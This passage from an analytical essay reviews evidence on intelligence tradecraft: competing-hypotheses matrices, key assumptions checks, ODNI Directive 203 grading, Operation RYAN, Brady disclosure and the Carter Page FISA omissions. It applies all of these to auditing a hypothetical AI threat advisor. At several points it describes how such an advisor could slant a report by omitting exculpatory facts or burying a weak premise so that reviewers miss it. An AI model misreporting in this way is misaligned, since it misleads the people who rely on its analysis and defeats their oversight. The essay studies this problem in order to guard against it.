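ACH did make analysts much better at judging which evidence was useful. The analysts rated how useful each characteristic was for identifying the tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without. But this did not make the analysts' final answers better. In the control group, the analysts who best recognised useful evidence also gave more accurate probabilities, while in the ACH group there was almost no such link. The researchers tentatively suggest that analysts using ACH think hard about each row but then combine the rows with a crude rule. If so, an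 auditor should trust what a matrix shows about individual items of evidence more than its ranking of the hypotheses.

### Correcting and averaging the judgments

The researchers also improved the answers afterwards with simple statistics. They replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the nearest set that added up to 100%. If an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, the correction took 5 points off each. This reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15 and removed nearly all of the difference between the two groups. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points, 61% below the original. Averaging the answers of only three analysts achieved most of this further gain.

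These improvements are less impressive beside two answers that require no analysis at all, whose errors follow from the table of tribes above.

| Source of the four probabilities | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 26 |
| Analysts not using ACH | 21 |
| All analysts, corrected to total 100% | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 9.5 |
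| All analysts, corrected and averaged | 9 |

Someone who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25% would have beaten the typical analyst, even after the correction. Someone who gave the population shares as their answer would have done almost as well as all 50 analysts combined. Averaging reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount to the analysts' error, because it pulls random numbers towards 25%. However, averaging the analysts' answers also steadily improved their ranking of the tribes, which did not happen with random numbers, so the analysts had some information to pool.

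Both groups did poorly, which weakens the comparison between them. When the researchers shuffled each analyst's own corrected answers among the tribes, the error rose only from 13 points to 16. The analysts' answers gave little indication of which tribe was most likely, and the researchers accept that this made any effect of ACH harder to detect.

### How analysts applied the steps

Dhami, Belton and Mandel later examined the analysts' written work from the same experiment. Most of the ACH group did not follow the rule that only evidence against a hypothesis counts. Across the two groups, most analysts added up the evidence for and against each hypothesis. In the control group, 80% drew up an ACH-style matrix without being told to. The experiment was therefore closer to a comparison of official ACH with the analysts' own version than of structure with no structure.

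*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that analysts using ACH were also less likely to take account of the tribes' population shares, which are the priors in this task. The ACH group's final conclusions matched their preceding judgments less often than the control group's did, although the numbers were small.

These findings weaken the case for using a matrix as an audit trail. Most of the analysts did not base their conclusions on the inconsistency scores, though an auditor given their matrices would naturally assume they had.

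### Order effects, double counting and weak sources

Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario in 2019. According to Karvetski and Mandel, she found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial-position effects, in which the order of the evidence changes how people interpret it. An AI advisor that drafts a report also chooses the order in which readers see the facts, so a matrix would not protect them from the effects of that order either.

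Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin asked mock analysts to judge three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Afterwards, their probabilities were less coherent and the group's averages were less accurate. ACH users also tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence, which is the double counting that the State B matrix allows. They did this even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

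One objection to these experiments is that real intelligence does not come with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, six cases with vaguer evidence. In each case, a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check worded in terms such as "likely" and claims from two informants, graded for reliability and credibility on a NATO scale. Participants first stated what probability they attached to each phrase and grade. Because the cases had no correct answers, the researchers tested whether participants' later judgments were consistent with those probabilities and with one another.

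ACH gave no advantage on any of these tests. Participants in both groups gave the two explanations probabilities that tended to add up to more than 100%, judged equivalent cases differently, and changed their minds too little in response to the evidence.

The ACH group also treated uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side. For example, an informant whose reliability "cannot be judged" might make a "possibly true" claim that the suspect is a street artist. In an earlier survey, intelligence experts put the chance that such a claim was true at 53% on average, so it should change almost nothing. But in the paper's sample matrix, it lowers the gang-member hypothesis's score by half a point. Eight such informants would lower a hypothesis's score as much as one completely reliable source.

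### The layout of the table

Whether a table lists hypotheses in rows or columns may affect the result. In one experiment, 161 staff and students at a UK university saw 12 items of evidence already rated against two hypotheses. Participants would choose hypothesis A if they counted only supporting evidence, and B if they took account of contrary evidence. Some saw the usual ACH layout with hypotheses in columns, some saw hypotheses in rows, and some read the same information as text. Most people who saw hypotheses in rows chose B. Most of the others chose A, although the split in the ACH layout could have been due to chance.

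This may be because people normally read across, and a row puts everything about one hypothesis together. The layout did not affect whether participants noticed changes in the credibility of the evidence. The experiment tested only the table, not all of ACH, but swapping a table's rows and columns takes little effort.

The same researchers gave similar problems, in the usual layout, to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, so the bias that ACH is meant to correct was not very common. Nine people relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Three of those nine changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with 98% of those who weighed both sides.

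### Experts who work for one side

Recent tests come mostly from law. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues taught 191 law students about either ACH or bias in general, then had them choose questions to investigate in a criminal case. Both groups mainly chose questions that could clear the suspect and gave similar ratings of the suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

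Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, studied a situation closer to the problem of a slanted advisor. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to act as expert witnesses in a case of suspected child sexual abuse. Each participant learned from a letter and a phone call that they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court. The letters and calls from the defence and the alleged victim's lawyers stressed the sender's side of the case. All participants then read the same ambiguous case file.

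About half of the participants used ACH to compare three hypotheses: that the account was true, that it was a deliberate lie, and that other people had influenced it. The others followed the standard German procedure, which also requires experts to rule out alternative explanations but doesn't use a matrix. All participants then named the evidence they found most compelling. The researchers scored each person's choices from −1 (every item favoured the defence) to +1 (every item favoured the alleged victim's side).

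| Participant worked for | Standard procedure | ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged victim's lawyers | −0.66 | −0.71 |
| Court | −0.72 | −0.78 |
| Defence | −0.80 | −0.94 |

The scores are negative throughout, probably because German experts learn to doubt an account until they have excluded the alternatives. Even so, experts working for the defence chose significantly more one-sided evidence than those working for the alleged victim's lawyers. ACH did not significantly change this. Immediately after rating their evidence against all three hypotheses, 26 of the 31 defence experts who used ACH chose only evidence that helped the defence.

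Participants also rated how likely the account was to be true, and the three groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The slant showed up in the evidence participants emphasised but not clearly in their conclusions, so an auditor who compared only conclusions could have missed it.

The effect of the client was small, though, and barely statistically significant. The participants had no previous training in ACH, and the sample fell short of the 206 people planned. In an earlier study (2025), Otzipka and Volbert had also found that ACH did not help people recognise diagnostic evidence. That conflicts with the result from the 50 UK analysts, so the one clear benefit of ACH may depend on the task or the training.

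### The case for ACH despite these results

Reviews of the evidence disagree. Coulthart's 2017 review of 12 structured techniques judged ACH effective and its evidence base highly credible, but most of the experiments above had not yet appeared. Chang and colleagues argued in 2018 that ACH has no clear rules for weighing evidence and, according to Otzipka and Volbert, raised the concern that it may structure a biased assessment without correcting it. A later review of six experiments found little or no overall benefit and advised intelligence services not to make ACH compulsory. Several of the negative experiments share authors, particularly Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, but Whitesmith, Maegherman's team, and Otzipka and Volbert got similar results with different tasks.

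Advocates of ACH can fairly complain about small samples, especially in the early studies, but the best result in its favour also came from a small sample, of 12 people. None of the larger experiments, with 159, 191 and 227 participants, found that ACH improved judgment, though none of them used working intelligence analysts.

Short training explains some results better than others. Participants in the graffiti experiment had one slide of instruction and some guidance along the way. The 50 UK analysts had taken their own organisation's ACH course, which is the training analysts get in practice. No one in these experiments had years of experience with ACH, so the results don't show whether long practice helps.

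The objection that the tasks are artificial is weaker now that researchers have used numerical evidence, vague evidence, a real naval accident and a detailed legal file. But in most of these tasks, the researchers gave participants the hypotheses. ACH may well help most in Heuer's first step, listing the hypotheses, and an experiment that supplies the list cannot measure that benefit.

ACH could also plausibly work better in teams, where colleagues can compare their matrices, but the experiments neither support nor refute this. Averaging individual answers on a computer does not test it, because the group members never hear each other's arguments.

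Finally, accuracy scores don't measure transparency. A manager may find a matrix easier to question than three pages of prose, even if the analyst's conclusion is no better. The experiments provide little evidence about readers, but they show that a matrix can misrepresent how its author reached a conclusion. Most of the UK analysts who had to use ACH combined the evidence in their own way. A service that wants transparency would need to check whether the matrix determined the judgment.

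### Honest and dishonest analysts

All of these experiments tested whether ACH helps people who are trying to reach the right answer, not whether it exposes people who are trying to mislead. Even the experts working for the defence were not told to deceive anyone, and no judge or opposing expert tried to detect the slant from their matrices.

If ACH does not stop sincere people from favouring their own side, it seems unlikely to stop an advisor that has a reason to slant its analysis. But a matrix could help reviewers detect a slant even if it did not help the person who filled it in avoid one. To test this, researchers would have to tell some analysts to argue for a false conclusion, give honest analysts the same case file, and see whether reviewers could tell their matrices apart.

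Otzipka and Volbert detected a slant only by comparing groups who had read the same file for different clients. A single expert's score of −0.9 would not have been enough to show a slant, because the file itself might have favoured the defence. An auditor who receives one matrix from one AI advisor cannot make this comparison.

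## Key assumptions checks and the grading of analytic standards

Every rating in a competing-hypotheses matrix depends partly on the analyst's assumptions, such as that an army expecting casualties would stock blood early. In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists these assumptions and considers what would follow if each were false. Under official US standards, intelligence reports should state their most important assumptions, and reviewers grade finished reports against those standards.

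### The four steps

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, the 2009 manual that praised ACH, also covers the key assumptions check. An online summary, mattdot's *Key Assumptions Check*, gives the procedure in four steps:

1. The analysts write down their current judgment where the whole team can see it.
2. They list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgment to hold.
3. They challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
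4. They cut the list to the premises the judgment cannot do without, and note what information would undermine each one.

Many analysts also sort the premises as supported, supported with caveats, or unsupported. Product on Purpose's *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping*, an entry in a catalogue of reasoning methods, traces this sorting to a later textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson. In their version, unsupported premises become key uncertainties that need more research.

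Suppose the AI advisor's report on State B mentions only the armour and the cancelled leave, and warns that an attack may be coming. A check might produce this list (the ratings are invented for illustration).

| Premise | What would undermine it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The forces near the border are there because of us | Unrest in State B's border province, a threat from a third country, or a scheduled exercise | Unsupported |
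| State B cancels leave mainly before real operations | Records of cancelled leave before past exercises | Supported with caveats |
| The armoured units are fit to attack | Reports that they are short of crews or fuel | Supported |

The first premise is the most useful to question. Anyone who looked for a scheduled exercise would soon find State B's advance notice in the case file. "Because of us" could also be true in an unexpected way, if State B is reacting to something its neighbour did. Levine (2021), in *Principles of Intelligence Analysis*, recalls finding more than once that US covert action had prompted a foreign state's behaviour. He discovered those operations by chance, and an analyst who did not know about them might have thought the foreign leaders were irrational.

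No controlled study has tested whether the key assumptions check makes judgments more accurate, according to Product on Purpose. The nearest evidence is a small 2016 RAND pilot study, in which reports that used structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes. Pherson has often said that about one in four assumptions fails when examined carefully, but no traceable study supports the figure.

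The standard example for teaching key assumptions checks was written with hindsight, when it was already known which assumptions had failed. During the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, investigators looked for a white man with military training who was acting alone and driving a white van. The sniper was a Black man with an accomplice, in a blue Chevrolet. A check would have shown that the van was a weak lead, since the suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans.

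### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found neither stockpiles of these weapons nor a revived nuclear programme. According to RAND, a US research organisation, the Senate's intelligence committee found that most of the estimate's main conclusions either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it.

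The committee blamed much of this on a shared presumption that Iraq had active and growing weapons programmes, which led analysts to treat ambiguous reports as confirmation and play down contrary ones. In 2005, a presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction described a narrower mistake. Analysts had noticed more activity in satellite images of suspected chemical weapons sites and took it as a sign that Iraq was moving weapons. They did not realise that the United States had started photographing the sites more often.

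Congress responded with a reform law in 2004, before the commission had finished. According to McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, the law required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to put a person or office in charge of analytic integrity. Their job was to ensure that finished reports were timely, objective, free of political considerations, based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft. ODNI set out the details in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it first issued in 2007 and replaced in 2015.

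### What Directive 203 requires

The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets five general standards. Four are objectivity, political independence, timeliness and the use of all available sources. The fifth requires reports to meet nine tradecraft standards.

| | Subject | What a report should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods |
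| 2 | Uncertainty | State how likely events are and explain the causes of doubt |
| 3 | Assumptions | Separate intelligence from assumptions and judgments |
| 4 | Alternatives | Identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses |
| 5 | Relevance | Address the reader's concerns and the implications |
| 6 | Argument | Reason clearly and acknowledge significant supporting and contrary information |
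| 7 | Consistency | Explain any change from earlier judgments |
| 8 | Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments possible, including difficult ones |
| 9 | Visuals | Use images and charts where they help |

The third standard comes closest to a key assumptions check. Reports should state an assumption when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important gap in the information, and should explain what follows if it is wrong. The fourth standard covers much of what an ACH matrix is for, and the sixth covers part of what an exculpatory list would contain. But the directive names neither technique, so an analyst can comply without carrying out the steps of either. It also leaves the analyst to decide which assumptions are linchpins and which contrary facts are significant.

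Most of the tradecraft standards describe what analysts "should" do, but an analyst who expresses a probability in words must use a fixed scale. On that scale, "almost no chance" means 1% to 5% and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. State B's probability of attack is 1.2% on the full case file, which is "almost no chance", and 12.2% on the two-fact report, which is "very unlikely". The leader in the earlier example should order an alert if the probability is above 10%. Because that threshold falls inside the "very unlikely" band, a leader given only that phrase could not tell whether the estimate was above or below it, even if the report followed the scale perfectly.

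ODNI has since made only technical amendments. In December 2022 it gave more independence to its analytic ombuds, an official who hears complaints about bias or politicisation, and in 2023 it required annual training in the standards. FAS's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows a separate directive on AI from January 2025 but no revision to Directive 203 in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the list also omits the 2022 and 2023 amendments. Directive 203 evidently remains in use, since ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts to follow it in new guidance in autumn 2026.

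### How reviewers grade reports, and how well they agree

Every US intelligence agency must run a programme that evaluates its reports against the standards. ODNI also reviews reports from across the agencies and sends its findings to Congress. Levine led the CIA's programme for five years, during which he and other veteran analysts examined thousands of reports after publication. He found that analysts too often skipped over key assumptions. For instance, they might write that a situation had "four major drivers" without defending the claim or admitting that it was an assumption.

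ODNI's reviewers use a rating scale that did not appear to be publicly available, according to *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019). For most standards, they choose between poor, fair, good and excellent, using a detailed description of each level. For the accuracy standard, they instead rate whether a judgment is unclear, conditional or unconditional, which measures how firmly the analyst committed to an answer, not whether the answer was right.

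An experiment published in 2019 tested whether different people using this scale give the same grades. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and elsewhere recruited 15 people who had marked essays and either held or were studying for research degrees. After two hours of training, the raters spent four days independently grading 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They used eight of the nine standards, leaving out consistency with earlier judgments because the invented problems had no earlier judgments.

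The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Reliability | Conventional description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

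Nearly two-thirds of the variation in a single rater's scores therefore did not reflect differences in the quality of the reports. The researchers advised using at least three raters and treating any grade from one person with extreme caution. Dropping the standard on visuals raised the reliability of three raters to 0.76, almost matching the 0.77 for six raters using all eight standards.

Averaging helps because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

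k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.366, the unrounded figure for a single rater, the formula gives 0.90 for 15 raters, which matches the measured value, and 0.63 for three, which is slightly above the measured value. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the raters share. If 15 people grade the two-fact report on State B without seeing the case file, none of them will know about the advance notice, and they may agree almost perfectly on a high grade.

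The raters' comments suggest a related weakness. Some complained of "box-ticking", because the scale gave credit for including a feature even when it was badly done. One thought it rewarded reports simply for adding headings and separating types of information. Another noticed that a report could score very well without addressing the question. A report could even score better by saying less, since one that gave a probability without explaining it could earn a "fair", while one with a mistaken explanation lost marks.

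The raters were not intelligence professionals. Experienced reviewers might agree more often, but real reports are harder to judge than these short, self-contained problems. The experiment did not test whether highly graded reports tend to be right, and even perfect agreement among raters would not show that they do.

### Proposals for grading AI output

Directive 203 does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis. McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, proposes tests of whether an AI tool can meet the directive's third and fourth standards. The tool would have to cite its source documents, mark exact quotations and separate facts from its own descriptions of them. In his example, a surveillance team sees a suspected spy drive through stop lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. The tool should report those actions before calling the driving evasive, and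 should cite a source for what evasive driving looks like.

The tool would also have to keep its assumptions consistent, revise them when new information arrived, and explain why the evidence for each alternative explanation was less persuasive. These tests are sensible, and a reviewer could check most of them against the cited documents. The reviewer would catch a tool that wrote "State B claims to be holding an exercise" when the source contained only a routine notice but, as with an ordinary fact-check, would be less likely to catch one that left the notice out. For simplicity, McMahon also sets aside the requirement to explain what follows if an assumption is wrong, which is the most valuable part of a key assumptions check.

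Other proposals are less developed. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* asks how the US Air Force could verify that a language model's summaries comply with Directive 203, but offers no method. The Cipher Brief's 2026 opinion article on tradecraft recommends extending the standards to an AI system's data inputs, its prompts and the reasons for choosing the model. That would help a reviewer find out whether the advance notice reached the advisor, or whether a leading question shaped the report.

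An agency could also use language models to grade every report cheaply. But 15 copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, so they would not be independent raters, and averaging their grades would achieve much less than it did in Melbourne. Models that grade other models may also bunch their scores too closely to separate good reports from mediocre ones.

### Whether the standards have become a performance

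The same Cipher Brief article warns that tradecraft could become "a performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise" with little connection to national security, though its author supports the standards and wants to modernise them. According to National Intelligence University (2024), harsher critics say that grading after publication measures the output of an obsolete production line.

There is some evidence for this complaint. The Melbourne raters saw reports earn marks for having the right parts, and Levine calls the sourcing in CIA reports "often pro forma". An AI advisor would make the problem worse, because a language model can fill in every required section in seconds, whereas a human analyst who finds the assumptions section tedious may at least think of something while writing it.

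Defenders of the standards can reply that even a routine record is useful later. If a report states that State B cancels leave mainly before real operations, and State B then cancels leave for three exercises in a row, reviewers can find the failed premise and every other report that relied on it. If the list omits the possibility of an exercise, reviewers can see that nobody raised it. Levine's reviewers found serious faults after publication, including charts that contradicted the text. One study listed factors likely to lead to a bad outcome without noting that the same factors were present when things had gone well. The reviewers caught this failure of diagnosticity even though the study left out the facts that exposed it.

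The Iraq inquiry only partly supports this reply. The Senate committee could show that the estimate overstated the intelligence because it had the underlying reports for comparison. A list of assumptions would have sped up the work but would not have revealed the problem on its own. This is a reason to keep an AI advisor's whole case file and a log of what the system read, as well as its completed forms.

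Reviewers can also disagree about what a record shows. In February 2026, after an outside advisory board had reviewed hundreds of reports, the CIA retracted or revised 19 and published redacted versions of three. The agency said it was removing bias. *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, an article in The Contrarian by a former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief, found clear judgments, cited sources and no advocacy in the three published reports. Several other former officials agreed. The split may reflect politics more than grading error, but in either case the written standards did not resolve the disagreement.

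In *What They Want to Hear* (July 2026), Curlee argues that political pressure is damaging US intelligence despite its analytic standards, layers of review and ombudsmen. She describes firings and revoked security clearances that teach analysts to keep quiet. If she is right, analysts may avoid writing down an unwelcome assumption because someone could later trace it to them. An AI advisor has no career to protect, but its developer or the agency that configures it may have similar reasons to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

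All of these reviews also came after publication, and in the Iraq case after the war had begun. National Intelligence University reports that supporters and many critics agree that the standards raise the minimum quality of analysis but do not improve the best work. That is a reasonable case for keeping the standards, but it does not make a high grade good evidence that a particular threat report is balanced.

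### How a correct list can miss the decisive assumption

A long list of assumptions is easy to produce. In a trial that mattdot describes, the security analyst Scott Roberts used GPT-4, a model now several generations old, to find the assumptions in a report on North Korean IT workers. It found about 30, of "varying quality". Because the software processed the report in pieces, the model often missed relevant evidence elsewhere in the document. A newer model could read the whole report at once, but someone would still have to work out which of the 30 assumptions mattered. That is the purpose of the check's fourth step, and an advisor trying to hide a weak premise could skip it and leave the premise among 29 harmless ones.

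A more serious problem is that the decisive assumption may be missing from the list, sometimes because the question already contains it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly framed question. An analyst who accepts it can carefully list assumptions about storage sites, transport and concealment without asking whether the weapons exist. Similarly, if an official asks how soon State B could strike, the advisor may list correct premises about fuel, roads and bridges without noticing that the question also assumes State B wants to strike.

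Analysts also tend to list assumptions about the other country and forget assumptions about how they are observing it. In the Iraqi satellite example, the analysts could have examined every assumption about Iraq's chemical weapons and still been wrong, because the decisive assumption was about the American photography schedule.

The two-fact report on State B rests on the same kind of assumption, that the armour and the cancelled leave fairly represent the case file. Suppose an advisor lists the premise that both reports are accurate, and a reviewer confirms it. If the armour report had been wrong, ignoring it would have lowered the probability of attack from 12.2% to 9.1%, and ignoring the leave report instead would have lowered it to 6.9%. Both reports are accurate, so the estimate stays at 12.2% after the check, even though including the two missing facts would have lowered it to 1.2%.

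The estimate therefore depends more on the premise about fair selection than on either premise the reviewer checked, and it is the only false premise of the three. Directive 203 covers it in principle, since analysis should draw on all relevant information available. But a reviewer can test it only by reading the case file, and the advisor that would have to put it on the list also selected the facts.

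## Required disclosure of evidence against hostile intent, and its models in law

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, set up Operation RYAN, a reporting programme named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It collected only signs that the West was about to launch one. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, introduced the idea to his officers in a secret speech on 25 March 1981. The National Security Archive (2018) notes that there was no evidence that NATO intended such an attack.

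KGB stations abroad received lists of indicators to watch. According to the Nuclear Museum, officers in London had to report changes in British officials' routines, unusually high or low numbers of lit windows at night, and the price donor centres paid for blood. British donors were unpaid, so there was no price to report.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, wrote that stations felt obliged to send alarming information even if they did not believe it. In his account, which Jones quotes in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, headquarters was alarmed by the reports it had asked for and demanded more. Each report could still have been accurate. An officer who saw lights on late at a ministry and assumed that the staff were finishing a budget had to report the lights but did not have to report the likely explanation. The claim that officers disbelieved their own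 reports depends heavily on Gordievsky. The indicators are better documented, because the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) survives in East German files.

### How serious the 1983 war scare was

In November 1983 NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Many scholars believe that Soviet leaders feared a real attack and that the exercise brought the two sides close to war. Other observers dismissed the war scare as Soviet disinformation. The CIA (1997) concluded in a study of RYAN that the fear was probably genuine. A US presidential advisory board had reached a similar view in 1990, finding "little doubt at the top of the Soviet intelligence services" about where US policy was heading (quoted in The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped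 Into a Nuclear War*).

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that the Warsaw Pact's observers watched the exercise calmly. Some of the dates support him. Unredacted (2014) reports that the KGB created a division to run RYAN only in July 1984, and the surviving catalogue of indicators dates from November 1984. But KGB headquarters sent its stations a directive stressing the search for signs of attack in February 1983, so some reporting was under way before the exercise.

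Both sides may be partly right, since intelligence chiefs could have been frightened while the officers who watched the exercise were not. If Miles is right about the observers, RYAN's indicators did not mislead people who had a separate view of NATO's activity. But RYAN's design would deserve no credit for this, because it required stations to send alarming reports whether or not anyone believed them.

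### The exculpatory list as a procedure

An exculpatory list would require the evidence that RYAN's stations had no duty to send. Directive 203 already asks analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information but does not tell them how to find it. A full procedure could have five steps:

1. Before searching, the analyst defines what counts. An item is exculpatory if it is less likely when an attack is coming than when one is not. The definition should also cover anything that weakens the evidence for an attack, such as doubts about the informant who reported the armour.

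2. The analyst goes through the whole case file item by item and records what has been checked.

3. The analyst lists each exculpatory item with its source and its strength.

4. The analyst states which signs of an attack the search failed to find, and how likely it was to find them if they existed.

5. The analyst states how the judgment would change if the items were true, both one at a time and together.

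For the two-fact report on State B, the list might look like this, with an invented informant. Each strength is how many times more likely the item is if no attack is coming than if one is, given the armour and the cancelled leave. The figures are slightly lower than the earlier ratios of 4.5 and 3, which compared an attack only with an exercise and not with a show of force.

| Item added to the report | Source | Strength | Probability of attack |
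|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 12.2% |
| Field hospitals without blood stocks | An informant | 4.3 to 1 | 3.1% |
| Exercise notified in advance | State B | 2.5 to 1 | 5.3% |
| Both | | 11 to 1 | 1.2% |

The fourth step is the easiest to do badly, because the absence of a sign means little if nobody could have seen it. Suppose State B would call up its reservists before 80% of attacks and 10% of exercises, and its neighbour would notice 90% of call-ups. The chance of seeing no call-up is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 before an attack and 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 before an exercise, so seeing none favours the exercise by 3.25 to 1. If the neighbour would notice only 10% of call-ups, the two figures are 0.92 and 0.99, and seeing none is almost no evidence either way. Similarly, a KGB officer's truthful report that the price of British blood had not risen would have given no reassurance, because British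 donors were unpaid.

The procedure also does not specify who carries it out. Courts have long given this job to the side making the accusation.

### The prosecutor's duty to disclose

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate the Constitution if they withhold favourable evidence that the defence has requested and that is "material" to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. John Brady had admitted taking part in a fatal robbery but said that his companion had done the killing. The prosecution showed Brady's lawyer some of the companion's statements but withheld the one in which the companion confessed to the killing.

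In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), the court defined evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. An appeal judge can apply this test to the record of a finished trial, but a prosecutor has to apply it before the trial, without knowing what the defence will argue and usually while believing that the defendant is guilty. The defence can hardly challenge the prosecutor's decision, because it does not know what the prosecutor left out.

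The court tightened the rule in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995). Prosecutors must find out what favourable evidence the police hold, and judges must consider all the withheld items together. The State B case shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose a missed attack would do 40 times as much harm as a needless alert. The leader should then order an alert if the probability of attack is above about 2.4%. Adding either missing fact alone to the two-fact report leaves the probability above that threshold, at 3.1% or 5.3%, but adding both lowers it to 1.2%. An advisor that tested the facts separately could therefore call each one immaterial and leave both out, even though together they change the decision.

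Officials often fail in this duty in cases that end in a wrongful conviction. In a 2020 report on 2,400 US exonerations since 1989, the National Registry of Exonerations found that officials, including police, had concealed exculpatory evidence in 44% of them. This rate can't be applied to all prosecutions, because known exonerations are a small and unusual group, and some came about because somebody found the concealed evidence.

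Some states have responded by relying less on the prosecutor's judgment. Since 2014 Texas has required prosecutors to let the defence inspect much of their file on request, so the defence can search for helpful evidence itself instead of trusting the prosecutor's selection. A leader who reads a threat report has no opposing lawyer to search the evidence behind it.

### Surveillance applications, where the judge hears one side

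The leader's position is closer to that of a judge on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, the government must usually show this court probable cause to believe that a target is a foreign power or its agent. Only the government takes part in the proceedings. A defendant in an ordinary criminal case may later challenge a wiretap in open court, but FISA orders had never faced that kind of scrutiny as of 2019, when Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, described the system to the Senate (*DOJ OIG FISA Report*).

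The FBI's own policy required every application to give a "full and accurate" account of the facts. Under the Woods Procedures, agents also had to keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement. If a statement came from an informant, the agent had to show only that the application reported the informant's words correctly, and did not need a second source. Because the procedures checked only what an application said, they could not find facts it left out.

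In 2016 and 2017 the FBI used four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, for about 11 months. A different judge approved each one. Horowitz found seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application and a total of 17 by the last.

One omission concerned Page's relationship with another US government agency, which had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers, and one of those contacts overlapped with facts that the FBI used against him. The Justice Department lawyer drafting the application had asked the FBI case agent whether Page had such a relationship. The agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", although the other agency had given the FBI the correct dates a month earlier. A direct question usually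 makes people more likely to disclose a problem, but the lawyer depended on the agent for the answer.

The application also quoted remarks Page made to an informant in October 2016 that supported the FBI's theory, but left out his denials that he had met two Russians close to the Kremlin. The allegation of those meetings came from reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to investigate Trump's ties to Russia. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI information that raised serious doubts about the reports, but the three renewal applications omitted it.

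The first application did include some exculpatory evidence, citing Page's denials in two news articles and in a letter to the FBI's director. An auditor who checked only whether the application included evidence in Page's favour would have passed it. But public denials are weak evidence, since a guilty person would probably make them too. Page had also spoken to an informant. He presumably did not know the person was an informant, so what he said deserved more weight, but the judge did not see it.

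Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence of intentional misconduct by the case agents, but he did not receive satisfactory explanations either. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's relationship with the other agency. Like an AI advisor's report, the finished document did not show whether each omission came from carelessness, belief in Page's guilt or dishonesty.

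Horowitz declined to speculate whether the court would have decided differently with full information. The Justice Department later accepted that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information*. The court had learned of a few problems in 2018. It learned of most of the others on the day the inspector general's report came out, according to its *Misc. 19-02 Order* (2019). The report came out more than three years after the first application. To find the omissions, the inspector general's team had examined over a million documents and conducted more than 170 interviews.

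Horowitz's first recommendation was close to an exculpatory-evidence checklist. He wanted the FBI to revise the form agents send to Justice Department lawyers when they request an application. Agents would have to identify any information that tended to disprove the allegation, did not support it or was inconsistent with it, and anything bearing on the reliability of each informant.

### The follow-up audit of 29 applications

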